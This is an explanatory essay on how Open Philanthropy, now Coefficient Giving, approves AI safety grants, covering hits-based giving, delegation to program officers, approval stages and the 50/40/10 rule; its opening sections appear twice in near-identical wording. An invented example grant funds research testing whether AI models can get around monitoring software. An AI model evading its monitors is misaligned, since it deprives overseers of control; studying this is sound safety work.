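# Who decides on Open Philanthropy's AI grants: program officer discretion and internal approval

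## Why Open Philanthropy prefers to trust individual grantmakers

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, finds and recommends grants for wealthy donors. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. The organisation is a large funder of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes.

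Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two former hedge fund colleagues, started in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. In 2011 Tuna and Moskovitz, who were setting up Good Ventures, asked GiveWell for guidance, and the two organisations began looking together for promising grants in any cause. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, this work was called GiveWell Labs, then the Open Philanthropy Project from 2014, and Open Philanthropy from late 2019. It split from GiveWell in June 2017, though Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, also sits on GiveWell's board (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) said it took its latest name because of its growing work for other donors. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger put those donors'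 share at just over $200 million, in a year when the organisation directed more than $1 billion.

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. For years it called this work "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence", then renamed it "Navigating Transformative AI" in October 2025. Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) lists three lines of work: technical safety research, governance and policy, and training new people for the field. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for AI in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and a pace that should pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone the organisation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

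### Hits-based giving

Two donors cannot study every grant at that scale, so other people have to do most of the judging. How much those people should decide alone depends partly on what kind of giving the donors want.

Karnofsky, who ran the organisation in its early years, described the kind of grant he wanted in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. He compared two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. A grant's expected value is found by multiplying the good in each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For the second grant that is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, so Karnofsky counted the two as equally promising. If the second grant had the same chance of preventing 6,000 deaths, it would be the better grant, although it would still probably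 fail.

He suspected that much of the best philanthropy looks like a long shot. His approach, which he called hits-based giving, is modeled on venture capital. A funder accepts many failures because a few enormous successes can account for most of the good it does.

Karnofsky drew his evidence from history. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research into better crops and helped set off the Green Revolution, which people commonly credit with saving a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States spent heavily on long-term legal projects with no way of predicting success, and eventually changed the legal profession. These cases don't show how often such bets fail. Karnofsky conceded in a footnote that survivorship bias was possible, but replied that he had not drawn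 his examples from a huge pool. Two years later, in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said he had started from a casebook of a hundred philanthropic successes, and called the cases cherry-picked. McCormick's case is also a poor precedent for delegation, because she was spending her own money.

In the same interview he described a portfolio of ten grants in which nine fail miserably and one succeeds so hugely that it justifies all ten. One in ten is only an average, so some portfolios will have no successes. If each grant independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With thirty grants it is still about 4%. A program officer (the staff member who finds and recommends grants in one field) could therefore do exactly what the organisation wants for several years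 without a single success. Early results are a poor guide to whether an officer deserves trust, so the donors have to judge the reasoning behind the grants or the person recommending them.

### Projects, people and processes

*Projects, People and Processes* (Karnofsky, 2017) divides the ways a funder can delegate into three types and uses a hypothetical grant for research on new malaria treatments to show how they differ.

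Under a project-based approach, the program officer looks for research and presents it to the donor or the board, who decide whether the project is likely to work. Karnofsky objected that the person deciding knows less than the program officer, who knows less than the researchers. Any hierarchy has this problem, but he thought it was unusually bad in philanthropy, because a wealthy family often has no background in the field and does not work on it full time, and has no quick measure of performance to help it correct its mistakes.

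In a people-based approach, the program officer makes the judgement. The officer becomes convinced that the malaria research is worth funding, and the donor agrees without knowing the details. Karnofsky believed that this gives the best results when a funder does it well, but he acknowledged its risks. It depends on choosing the right people, and the only good test his organisation had found was to work with someone for an extended period. Deference can also allow arbitrary decisions, based on "relationships rather than merit". And a funder that simply looks for impressive people will tend to find those who have already succeeded in popular fields, which works against the aims of an organisation that wants to fund causes others neglect.

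The third approach is to trust a procedure. For example, a funder might invite proposals for malaria research, ask a panel of reviewers to score each one on fixed criteria, and combine the scores using a formula set in advance. The National Institutes of Health, the US government's funder of medical research, often works this way. Karnofsky granted that a good process draws on expert knowledge while avoiding the people-based approach's favouritism and risk of hiring the wrong people. He thought it suited governments, which need to look fair and avoid embarrassment. But he complained that applicants learn to write for the scoring system, that decisions are slow, and that rigid criteria exclude work nobody anticipated. Averaging many opinions also leaves little room for the unusual choices that hits-based giving depends on.

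Open Philanthropy took the people-based approach as its ideal but kept some project-based questioning as a check. Karnofsky said the aim was to find people who would decide as he and Tuna would if they had more expertise, context and time. Program officers still had to write up each grant, including the best case against it, and get Karnofsky and Tuna's approval. But he described the questions he and Tuna asked mainly as spot checks on whether they and the officer saw things alike. He also gave a rule of thumb, the 50/40/10 rule, for how much of a portfolio he and Tuna needed to find convincing themselves.

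He encouraged program officers to treat grantees in the same spirit. Once the planned activities looked sensible, Open Philanthropy tended to give money without restricting how it was used, in case the plans changed. So a donor might trust a program officer, who trusts the head of an organisation, who trusts a researcher, and the donor may know almost nothing about what the researcher does.

### The argument for few decision-makers

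Karnofsky's argument for keeping the number of deciders small starts with the program officer's knowledge. A program officer works on one field and knows things about it that an approver (a senior person who must agree to the grant) does not. Only some of that knowledge will go into a memo. His example was macroeconomic stabilisation policy, where the staff had formed their views over years of reading and talking with experts and could not easily summarise them for anyone else.

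When a grant needs the agreement of several people, each of them can weigh only the part of the case that the program officer manages to convey, and familiar merits are easier to convey than unfamiliar ones. Karnofsky concluded in the 2016 essay that a compromise among many people with different perspectives will probably be reasonable and defensible, but is unlikely to be extraordinary.

Suppose three people can each veto a grant, and each independently has a 50% chance of seeing the point of an odd but excellent proposal. Only one in eight such proposals would get through, compared with half if a single person decided.

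Of course vetoes stop bad grants too, and this is where I think a sceptic should press.

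## Why Open Philanthropy prefers to trust individual grantmakers

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, finds and recommends grants for wealthy donors. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. The organisation is a large funder of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes.

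Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two former hedge fund colleagues, started in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. In 2011, Tuna and Moskovitz came to GiveWell for guidance while setting up Good Ventures, and the two organisations began searching together for promising grants in any cause. This work was called GiveWell Labs, then the Open Philanthropy Project from 2014, and Open Philanthropy from late 2019 (Coefficient Giving, *Our History*). It split from GiveWell in June 2017, though Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, also sits on GiveWell's board (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) said it adopted its latest name because of its growing work for other donors. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger put those donors' share at just over $200 million, in a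 year when the organisation directed more than $1 billion.

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. It called this work "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" until October 2025, when it changed the name to "Navigating Transformative AI". Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) lists three lines of work: technical safety research, governance and policy, and increasing the number of researchers and practitioners in the field. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for AI in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and a pace that should pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, the organisation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

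### Hits-based giving

Two donors cannot study every grant at that scale, so other people have to evaluate most of them. How much the donors should let those people decide on their own depends partly on what kind of giving the donors want.

Karnofsky, who ran the organisation in its early years, described the kind of grant he wanted in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. He compared two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing. A grant's expected value is found by multiplying the good in each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For the second grant that is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, so Karnofsky counted the two as equally promising. If the second grant had the same chance of preventing 6,000 deaths, it would be the better one, although it would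 still probably fail.

He suspected that much of the best philanthropy looks like a long shot. He calls his approach "hits-based giving" and models it on venture capital: a funder accepts many failures because a few enormous successes can account for most of the good it does.

Karnofsky drew his evidence from history. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research into better crops that helped set off the Green Revolution, which people commonly credit with saving a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States spent heavily on long-term legal projects whose success they could not predict, and ended up changing the legal profession. These cases do not show how often such bets fail. Karnofsky conceded in a footnote that survivorship bias was possible, but said he had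 not drawn his examples from a huge pool. Two years later, in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he had started from a casebook of a hundred philanthropic successes, and he called the cases cherry-picked. McCormick is also an imperfect precedent for delegation, since she was spending her own money.

In the same interview he described a portfolio of ten grants in which nine fail miserably and one succeeds so hugely that it justifies all ten. If each grant has a 10% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that all ten fail is about 35% (0.9^10). With thirty grants it is still about 4%. A program officer (the staff member who finds and recommends grants in one field) could therefore do exactly what the organisation wants for several years without a single success. Because early results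 are a poor guide to whether a program officer deserves trust, the donors have to judge the reasoning behind the grants, or the person.

### Projects, people and processes

In *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky (2017) sorted the ways a funder can delegate into three types and illustrated the differences with a single hypothetical grant for research on new malaria treatments.

Under a project-based approach, the program officer hears about the research and presents it to the donor or the board, who decide whether the project is likely to work. Karnofsky objected that the person deciding knows less than the program officer, who in turn knows less than the researchers. Any hierarchy has this problem, but he thought it was unusually bad in philanthropy. A wealthy family often has no background in the field and does not work on it full time, and there is no quick measure of performance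 to help it correct its mistakes.

In a people-based approach, the program officer judges whether the malaria research is worth funding, and the donor accepts that judgement without knowing the details. Karnofsky believed that this gives the best results when a funder does it well, but he also acknowledged its risks. It depends on choosing the right people, and he knew of no quick and reliable way to do that; the only good test his organisation had found was to work with someone for an extended period. Deference can also allow arbitrary decisions, based on "relationships rather than merit". And a funder that simply looks for impressive people will tend to find those who have already succeeded in popular fields, which doesn't help an organisation that wants to fund causes others neglect.

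In a process-based approach, the funder trusts a procedure. It might invite proposals for malaria research, ask a panel of reviewers to score each one on several criteria, and combine the scores using a formula fixed in advance. The National Institutes of Health, the US government's funder of medical research, often works this way. Karnofsky granted that a good process draws on expert knowledge while avoiding the people-based approach's risks of favouritism and bad hires. He thought it suited governments, which need to look fair and avoid funding poor work. But he complained that applicants learn to write for the scoring system, that decisions come slowly, and that rigid criteria exclude work nobody anticipated. Averaging many opinions also leaves little room for the unusual choices that hits-based giving depends on.

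Open Philanthropy took the people-based approach as its ideal but kept some project-based questioning as a check. Karnofsky said the aim was to find people who would decide as he and Tuna would if the two of them had more expertise, context and time. Program officers still had to write up each grant, including the best case against it, and get Karnofsky and Tuna's approval. But he described their questions mainly as spot checks on whether they and the officer saw things alike. He also gave a rule of thumb, the 50/40/10 rule, for how much of a portfolio he and Tuna needed to find convincing themselves.

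He encouraged program officers to treat grantees in the same spirit. Once a grantee's plans looked sensible, Open Philanthropy tended to give money without conditions, in case the plans changed. So a donor might trust a program officer, who trusts the head of a research group, who trusts a researcher, and the donor may know almost nothing about the researcher's work.

### The argument for few decision-makers

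Karnofsky's argument for keeping the number of deciders small starts with the program officer, who works on one field and knows things about it that an approver (a senior person whose agreement the grant needs) does not. Only some of that knowledge will go into a memo. His example was macroeconomic stabilisation policy, where the staff had formed their views over years of discussion with experts and could not easily summarise them for anyone else.

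When a grant needs the agreement of several people, each of them can weigh only the part of the case that the program officer manages to convey. Unfamiliar merits are harder to convey than familiar ones. Karnofsky concluded in the 2016 essay that a compromise among many people with different perspectives will probably be reasonable and defensible, but is unlikely to be extraordinary.

Suppose three people can each veto a grant, and each independently recognizes the merit of an unusual but excellent proposal half the time. One in eight such proposals would get through, compared with half if only one person had to approve them.

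A sceptic could fairly object that vetoes also stop bad grants. If each of the three approvers would independently reject nine in ten odd and worthless proposals, only one in a thousand would get through, compared with one in ten under a single approver. A funder might gladly lose some excellent grants in exchange. The argument for few vetoes is strongest when approvers have so little context that they can barely tell an excellent odd proposal from a worthless one.

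Program officers who have to persuade others learn what persuades them, and this can affect which grants they propose. From what he had seen of other funders, Karnofsky thought that program officers often recommend the grants they can easily justify and hold back the ones they personally think best. Approvers can't notice this loss because they never see the missing proposals. Karnofsky worried that public explanations would have the same effect, so Open Philanthropy had program officers argue for a grant in an internal document, which other staff later adapted for publication.

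For this reason, one person leads each cause and Open Philanthropy tries to "minimize the number of veto points", as he described to Wiblin and Harris.

Nearly every step in this argument is an empirical claim. One is that a few grants produce most of the good. Another is that group decisions screen out the best grants more than the worst, which could be tested, and which Karnofsky introduced with the words "I would guess". The claim that staff censor themselves rests on his observation of other foundations. The least doubtful premise is that specialists know more than approvers, but knowing more about a field is different from predicting well which grants in it will succeed. Open Philanthropy also deliberately hired specialists with strong connections in their fields, and it acknowledged in the 2016 essay that program officers were sometimes friends with the people best placed to receive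 grants. The commitment to expected value is the only premise that is not empirical. A donor who would rather save 500 people for certain than gamble on saving 5,000 could accept all the factual claims and still reject the argument.

Berger supports this approach with the example of Lewis Bollard. Open Philanthropy hired Bollard in 2015 to lead its giving on farm animal welfare, when he was a couple of years out of law school, and said publicly that he might not have enough experience. Coefficient Giving now credits the grants of Bollard and his team with improving the lives of billions of animals. The example shows that trusting an individual can work, but it is only one hire, and his employer selected it afterwards because it had gone well.

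### What has changed since 2016

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the successor to the 2016 essay, cites the same two $1 million grants and makes the same case against consensus. It adds, by analogy, that if committees of seasoned professionals launched every startup, the world would have many solid companies and few breakthroughs. Senior leaders must still approve grants, but in practice they often defer to the staff closest to the work.

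Coefficient Giving's tone is now more careful, though. In 2016 Karnofsky opened by saying that his organisation was willing to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail, and he listed ordinary precautions it would not insist on, such as strong evidence or the agreement of experts. Coefficient Giving still doesn't require either of those, but it now tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and "legible outputs", and it turns a project down if it cannot tell what success would look like. It expects many of its grants to perform about as well as forecast, some to fail and others to be hits.

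Coefficient Giving has also given a reason to prefer the safer grant, which is that it suspects its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. In the example, if the true chance of the big success is 5% rather than the 10% the program officer estimated, the long shot prevents 250 deaths in expectation, half as many as the certain grant. Nobody could tell this from the estimate alone, and an error of five percentage points is easy to make about a speculative project. Coefficient Giving therefore asks the grant investigator, the person who leads the inquiry into a grant, to record forecasts and track them over time.

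These demands bring back some of the project-based approach. Someone outside the field can check a clear goal or a legible output, so the approver relies less on the program officer's word. The drawback, which Karnofsky feared, is that staff will favour grants whose merits are easy to show. The organisation also now looks for people with strong track records, which is in tension with his warning about funding those who have already succeeded.

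One of Open Philanthropy's favourite AI grants was $250,000 in 2019 for a student side project at Stanford, a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The programme had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It became MATS, which now trains around a hundred scholars at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The newer demand for legibility would probably not have ruled out the grant, since the students could have stated a clear goal and anyone could have counted the fellows, but the students could hardly have shown a track record.

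The organisation has cut the number of people who must approve a grant, even as it has asked more of grantees. In 2016, both Karnofsky and Tuna had to approve a grant. Coefficient Giving reports that a typical grant in its AI and biosecurity work now needs active sign-off from one person besides the grant investigator.

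## The steps an AI grant passes before it is paid

That sign-off comes partway through a longer process. As of April 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* divided it into five stages: strong interest, investigation, conditional approval, formal approval, and evaluation and close. Suppose three researchers are leaving a Californian university to start a nonprofit that will test whether AI models can get around the software that monitors them. They need $1.5 million for the first two years. A program officer who works on technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving meets one of them at a conference and becomes the grant investigator.

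### Strong interest

The investigator first talks to the researchers to learn roughly what they want to do and what they might ask for. If she still likes the idea, she writes a short account of it for a group of reviewers that includes her manager or another senior colleague. The relevant senior staff must sign off before she goes further. Coefficient Giving does not say how long this stage usually takes.

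At this point, senior staff agree only that the nonprofit is worth more of everyone's time, and they tell the investigator which doubts to settle. Open Philanthropy already had this check in 2016. Helen Toner, who then managed the logistics of its grants, explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that staff did not want a group to put a lot of work into making the case for a grant that Open Philanthropy had no interest in. She listed basic early questions, such as what is special about the grant, what the group could do with more or less money, who else might fund it, and what could go wrong.

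Many grants skip this stage. Some of Coefficient Giving's funds, which each cover one field, use it only for especially large or complex grants, and it has not said whether its AI teams do the same. Even the funds that normally require it tend to skip it for renewals that aren't much larger than the previous grant, and for discretionary grants, which a senior staff member recommends from a small pool without the standard approval process. They may also move open-call proposals straight to conditional approval. If the three researchers had applied through an open call, senior staff might not have read about them until the recommendation was finished, when it was too late to steer the inquiry.

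### Investigation

The investigator now asks what work the researchers plan to do, why it would matter, what obstacles they expect, and how they would use grants of different sizes. She also has to check their answers. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 career guide based partly on interviews with Coefficient Giving staff, recommends talking to neutral experts and to people who have worked closely with the applicants, because applicants may slant the facts in their own favour. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and the guide's author used to work there.) AI safety grantmakers rely less on calculations than grantmakers in some other fields do, and mostly use rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants.

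Two people may share the work on a large grant. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on the technical team, wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that he judges which research agendas are promising, while a generalist colleague looks into matters such as whether the organisation has a healthy board.

Investigators can also change what an applicant asks for before the request is approved. The researcher Jason Gross once asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. Mendel urged him to plan something more ambitious, and after several conversations Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, received $1 million to try to start a project in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs behave as intended. They later started a company, Theorem.

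The investigator can reject a proposal alone, but approving one takes at least two people. In Coefficient Giving's description, she seeks approval only if she concludes that the case is strong, and nobody reviews a decision to drop a proposal. This protects the donors better against funding a bad project than against missing a good one, which is in slight tension with hits-based giving. Some quick refusals are probably unavoidable, though. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for the information that would lead him to say no fastest, so that he can spend his time on the strongest proposals and avoid stringing other applicants along.

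A typical investigation takes one to three months, the same range Open Philanthropy gave in March 2025. At that time it told applicants to expect 2 to 10 hours of work, and its *Grantmaking Process* still gave that estimate in August 2025. By April 2026, Coefficient Giving had raised the estimate to around 20 hours without explaining why. The change could reflect heavier demands on applicants or just a more realistic estimate.

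The stated timelines for slow grants have become shorter. Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that larger or more complicated grants could take six to nine months or more, whereas Coefficient Giving now gives four to six months for complex and multi-year commitments. The 2025 version also said that an investigation could take a week or less if the grant was small or urgent, or if staff knew the organisation well. The 2026 version doesn't mention such short investigations, but very fast decisions still happen.

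In September 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that it had shortened its AI and biosecurity investigations further. Its example was a $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. A Fields Medal is rather weak evidence that someone can run an institute, so Coefficient Giving must have moved this fast partly because it was willing to decide with questions still open.

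Julian Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, wrote that AI safety funders in general seemed to be demanding less rigour from investigations than a year earlier, though he stressed that this was only his impression. He was commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), in which the team's leader, Luke Muehlhauser, appealed for more applicants under the name lukeprog.

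These durations exclude the time an applicant may wait before anyone opens an investigation. Muehlhauser mentioned that some existing grantees were in line for a renewal or expansion, but his staff had no capacity to look at them soon.

### Conditional approval

Conditional approval is the real funding decision. The investigator expands her first write-up and sends it to the approvers, who are her manager and senior leadership. They discuss it with her and decide whether to recommend the grant. According to Coefficient Giving, this often takes one to two weeks, and applicants typically don't have to provide anything more.

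The approvers can reject the grant or ask for changes. In the invented case, one of them might worry that three researchers with no administrative help will spend half their time on payroll and leases, and suggest paying for an operations manager. The investigator would propose this to the researchers, raise the budget to perhaps $1.8 million and resubmit the case. Coefficient Giving gives added hires and a narrower focus as examples of such changes, and says substantial changes happen occasionally.

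Approvers read a write-up that is largely an argument by someone who wants the grant to go ahead. Open Philanthropy tried to correct for this in its guidance to program officers, which Levine (2019) adapted in *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant*. Investigators had to imagine a smart, thoughtful friend who expected the grant to have no impact, and explain why that friend's argument was not decisive. The guidance also encouraged them to put numbers on their forecasts. Some write-ups included a rough cost-effectiveness calculation, which for work on long-term risks meant estimating how much the grant might reduce the chance of a global catastrophe.

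The guidance also included questions about money. Levine advised asking why a well-funded organisation could not pay for its favourite project with money it already had. If it would do the project anyway, a grant for that project in effect pays for something else. He also thought that applicants often ask for too little because they are guessing what a funder will accept, so staff would ask what they could do with twice as much. Program officers did not have to answer every question in the guidance.

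Busy senior staff can't repeat a months-long inquiry in one to two weeks, but they can test the reasoning and ask about gaps. That is why 80,000 Hours stresses clear writing. It says that if a grantmaker states which points the decision depends on and how good the evidence is, approvers can sign off quickly, "or push back for the right reasons". They are much less likely to catch a fact that the investigator never found.

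### From two founders to one approver

The people who approve grants have changed a good deal. In the organisation's very early days, the approval process was an email to Tuna, as Berger recalled in a 2024 letter for Open Philanthropy. By 2016, both Tuna and Karnofsky had to sign off. Another staff member sometimes questioned the case for a grant intensively but did not have to agree to it. An update in March 2017 left this process largely unchanged but gave discretionary grants a much shorter route.

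Open Philanthropy's published approval rule stayed on its website after the arrangement it described had ended. In April 2024 Toner's 2016 post still named Tuna and Karnofsky as the two approvers, although Karnofsky had by then stepped down as chief executive. By June 2026 the post required sign-off from "senior program staff and/or members of the Leadership team". The surrounding text still describes the organisation's first years, so a reader now could easily conclude that senior program staff were approving grants in 2016. The edit also doesn't show when the practice changed.

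In technical AI safety, the roles of handling and approving grants overlapped for at least one period. Ajeya Cotra, who took over that work in late 2022, described its history in *New roles on my team* (2023). All three people who had been running it left in 2021. For a while nobody was in overall charge, and Karnofsky personally handled the larger grants, including those to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, while a colleague handled the smaller ones. Karnofsky was also one of the two approvers under the published rule. Cotra did not say who checked the grants he handled, but if the rule still applied, Tuna was the only independent approver.

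In its 2025 descriptions, Open Philanthropy referred only to "senior leadership" and "internal decision makers". Coefficient Giving added the investigator's manager in April 2026 and had moved to sign-off by one person by September. It said this move was meant to bring decisions closer to the grantmakers with the most context, and that it had also cut steps that caused delay, particularly for grants clearly above its bar. It has not named those steps or said who usually signs off. Its phrase "active sign-off" may mean that other senior people can still see a grant and object to it, but that is a guess.

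In 2016, the hypothetical grant would have needed approval from both founders. Ten years later, approval from the head of the investigator's own team might be enough. The team head knows far more about AI safety than a founder who oversees every cause, which addresses Karnofsky's earlier complaint that approvers had too little context. But the team head also works with the investigator every day and probably shares many of her assumptions about the field.

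Berger wrote in 2024 that the donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, had become more involved, so some decisions that staff would recently have made alone would now reflect their input.

### Formal approval and payment

Once the approvers agree, the investigator tells the researchers and introduces them to Coefficient Giving's grants team, which collects the details it needs to process the grant. Coefficient Giving LLC, which employs most of the staff, generally recommends grants to another body instead of paying them itself. The recommendation may go to an affiliate called Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc., to the Good Ventures Foundation, or to a public charity that holds a donor-advised fund. The donor pays into this fund and recommends grants from it, but the charity has the legal right to decide. Coefficient Giving uses donor-advised funds at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National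 Philanthropic Trust.

The paying body can therefore refuse, and nobody can legally promise the researchers their money until it agrees. Its checks mainly concern whether it may lawfully pay them, and no one at this stage reassesses whether the research is likely to work. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, the usual check on a US charity is a search of the tax authority's database to confirm its status. A new nonprofit without that status can still receive a grant, but it commonly faces stricter checks and a longer wait. For a nonprofit abroad, staff typically collect its founding documents and either establish that it is equivalent to a US charity or take on a duty to monitor how it spends the money. This commonly takes 45 to 90 days. Staff also check its leaders' names against US sanctions lists.

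Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving have published the median number of days from the start of formal approval to payment for each group of grants.

| Type of grantee | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| US nonprofits, excluding universities | 25 | 22 |
| Individuals | 23 | 22 |
| Universities | 52 | 50 in the US, 76 abroad |
| International grantees | 47 | 40 for nonprofits, excluding universities |

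Only the first two rows can be compared directly, because the organisation divided universities and international grantees differently in the second year. Those rows show a small improvement at most.

These figures count from formal approval, after the decision to fund, so they leave out the months of investigation. Coefficient Giving's 2026 description introduces them as running from "Stage 3", which is conditional approval in its current numbering, but the column heading includes "Formal Approval". The same 2024 figures also appeared in August 2025, when the process had four numbered stages and the third was formal approval. If the invented grant spends two months in investigation and ten days with the approvers, and then takes the median time for a US nonprofit, the researchers get their money about three months after the investigation begins.

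The paying body very rarely refuses a grant. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that over 99.5% of the more than 3,500 grants it had formally recommended since its founding had gone ahead. Grantees themselves had cancelled most of the rest.

Coefficient Giving now gives the same percentage for a different group, grants that have passed conditional approval. This matters slightly because if a researcher takes another job after conditional approval but before the formal recommendation, the grant counts as a failure in the newer figure but is left out of the older one. In August 2025 Open Philanthropy was using a figure for 2016 that also covered conditionally approved grants. Of the approximately 200 grants it conditionally approved that year, over 98% went ahead.

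Every version of the figure counts only grants that the approvers have already accepted, so it could be over 99.5% whether they turned down half the write-ups they received or none. It also doesn't measure how often they change a proposal. The three researchers can reasonably start planning once they have conditional approval, but the figure gives them no reason for confidence before then.

### Evaluation and close

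After payment, the investigator usually remains the main contact. Coefficient Giving doesn't require formal written reports by default. For most grants, the investigator checks in periodically, commonly every six months, by phone or with a form, and asks about progress, difficulties and any questions left open at conditional approval. Some grants, especially small ones, have no check-ins. Researchers who want to change their programme or budget ask the program officer and copy the grants team, which may have to amend the paperwork once the change is approved.

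The law requires reports for some grants, including those to individuals and companies and those that involve lobbying. Coefficient Giving tells grantees that it typically doesn't see the reports they send to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, doesn't use them when it considers a renewal, and would like grantees to spend as little time on them as possible.

A renewal is the closest thing to a second decision on the same project. It requires another investigation, which can be faster than the first but focuses more on what the grantee has achieved. Levine wrote that staff use the predictions from the original write-up when considering a renewal. If those predictions were specific, approvers can hold the investigator to them, which is useful because the person who recommended the grant often also gathers the evidence about how it went.

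### What the organisation has not published

Coefficient Giving has published no dollar amount above which an AI grant needs a more senior approver. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Grantmakers & Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes four ranks but gives no spending limit for any of them. Senior program associates investigate grants and develop ideas for new ones. Associate program officers work with more autonomy and may be responsible for part of a team's strategy. Program officers are responsible for a significant fraction of that strategy, and senior program officers run a whole program area or a small team.

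Even junior staff handle large sums. Coefficient Giving put the average across its AI and biosecurity teams at more than $10 million per grantmaker per year. Muehlhauser expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. "Moving" money here means finding and investigating grants, not having the authority to approve them.

According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers at Coefficient Giving and elsewhere "ultimately make the call (usually with approval from senior staff)", but it doesn't list the exceptions to senior approval. Mendel wrote that he had received much more trust than he expected and could act on his own view of the field. He was recruiting for his team at the time, so he had a reason to stress the job's freedom, but his account fits the organisation's stated aim of deferring to the person closest to the work.

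Coefficient Giving's AI teams have published no guide comparable to the farm animal welfare team's. *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* limits what it calls experimental grants to $300,000 and two years. These grants need no budget and get a single check-in. The $300,000 limit applies to the size of these grants, not to what a program officer may approve alone. The guide also says a decision can take up to three months from a full application.

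The organisation also has not published how often approvers refuse a grant. That number would be useful but hard to interpret. Approvers who almost never refuse might be deferring to investigators they trust, as Karnofsky hoped they would. They might also have stopped weak proposals at the strong interest stage, or be working with investigators who have learned what they like and propose only that. An outsider would need to know how many proposals investigators dropped, and why, to tell these explanations apart.

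## The 50/40/10 rule and grants made at a program officer's discretion

In 2017 Open Philanthropy put rough numbers on how much its approvers should take on trust. Its 50/40/10 rule applied to everything that one program officer recommended, so a single grant could neither pass nor fail it. Toner set it out in March of that year:

- Senior staff should understand and agree with the case for each grant in at least 50% of a program officer's grantmaking.
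- For at least 90%, they should easily be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. This 90% includes the first 50%, which leaves up to 40% that they find plausible without being persuaded.
- Up to 10% can fail both tests. Open Philanthropy called these grants discretionary and generally gave them a much shorter approval process, with basic checks against creating risks for Open Philanthropy.

Three months later, Karnofsky described the rule as something he and Tuna had been experimenting with. His version is stricter about the first half of the portfolio, where he wanted "high excitement" as well as understanding. He would defer entirely on the last 10%, even where he and Tuna saw no reason to make a grant, as long as any harm it might do was manageable.

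That last condition can be hard to apply, because an approver who can't see why a grant might do good may not see how it could do harm either. A non-specialist can fairly easily spot legal trouble and bad publicity. But a program officer might want to fund a new method for training AI models to follow instructions. The method might make the models safer, or it might mainly make them more useful and speed up the race to build them. Judging which is more likely takes the same expertise as judging the grant. Toner's phrase, risks "for Open Philanthropy", suggests that the checks dealt mostly with risks that are easier to spot.

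### Money or number of grants

Consider a program officer who recommends $20 million a year. If the rule's percentages apply to money, at least $10 million must go to grants that convince senior staff. Up to $8 million more can go to grants they find merely plausible, and up to $2 million to discretionary grants.

If the same $20 million were split into 40 grants and the rule counted grants instead, senior staff would have to be convinced by at least 20 of them, up to 16 could be merely plausible, and up to four could be discretionary. If the other 36 grants averaged $250,000, they would total $9 million. The four discretionary grants could then take the remaining $11 million, which is 55% of the money, while making up only 10% of the grants.

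The opposite imbalance is possible if the rule is applied to money. The program officer could split $2 million into 40 discretionary grants of $50,000 and spend the other $18 million on 18 large grants. More than two-thirds of the grants would then get only the shorter approval.

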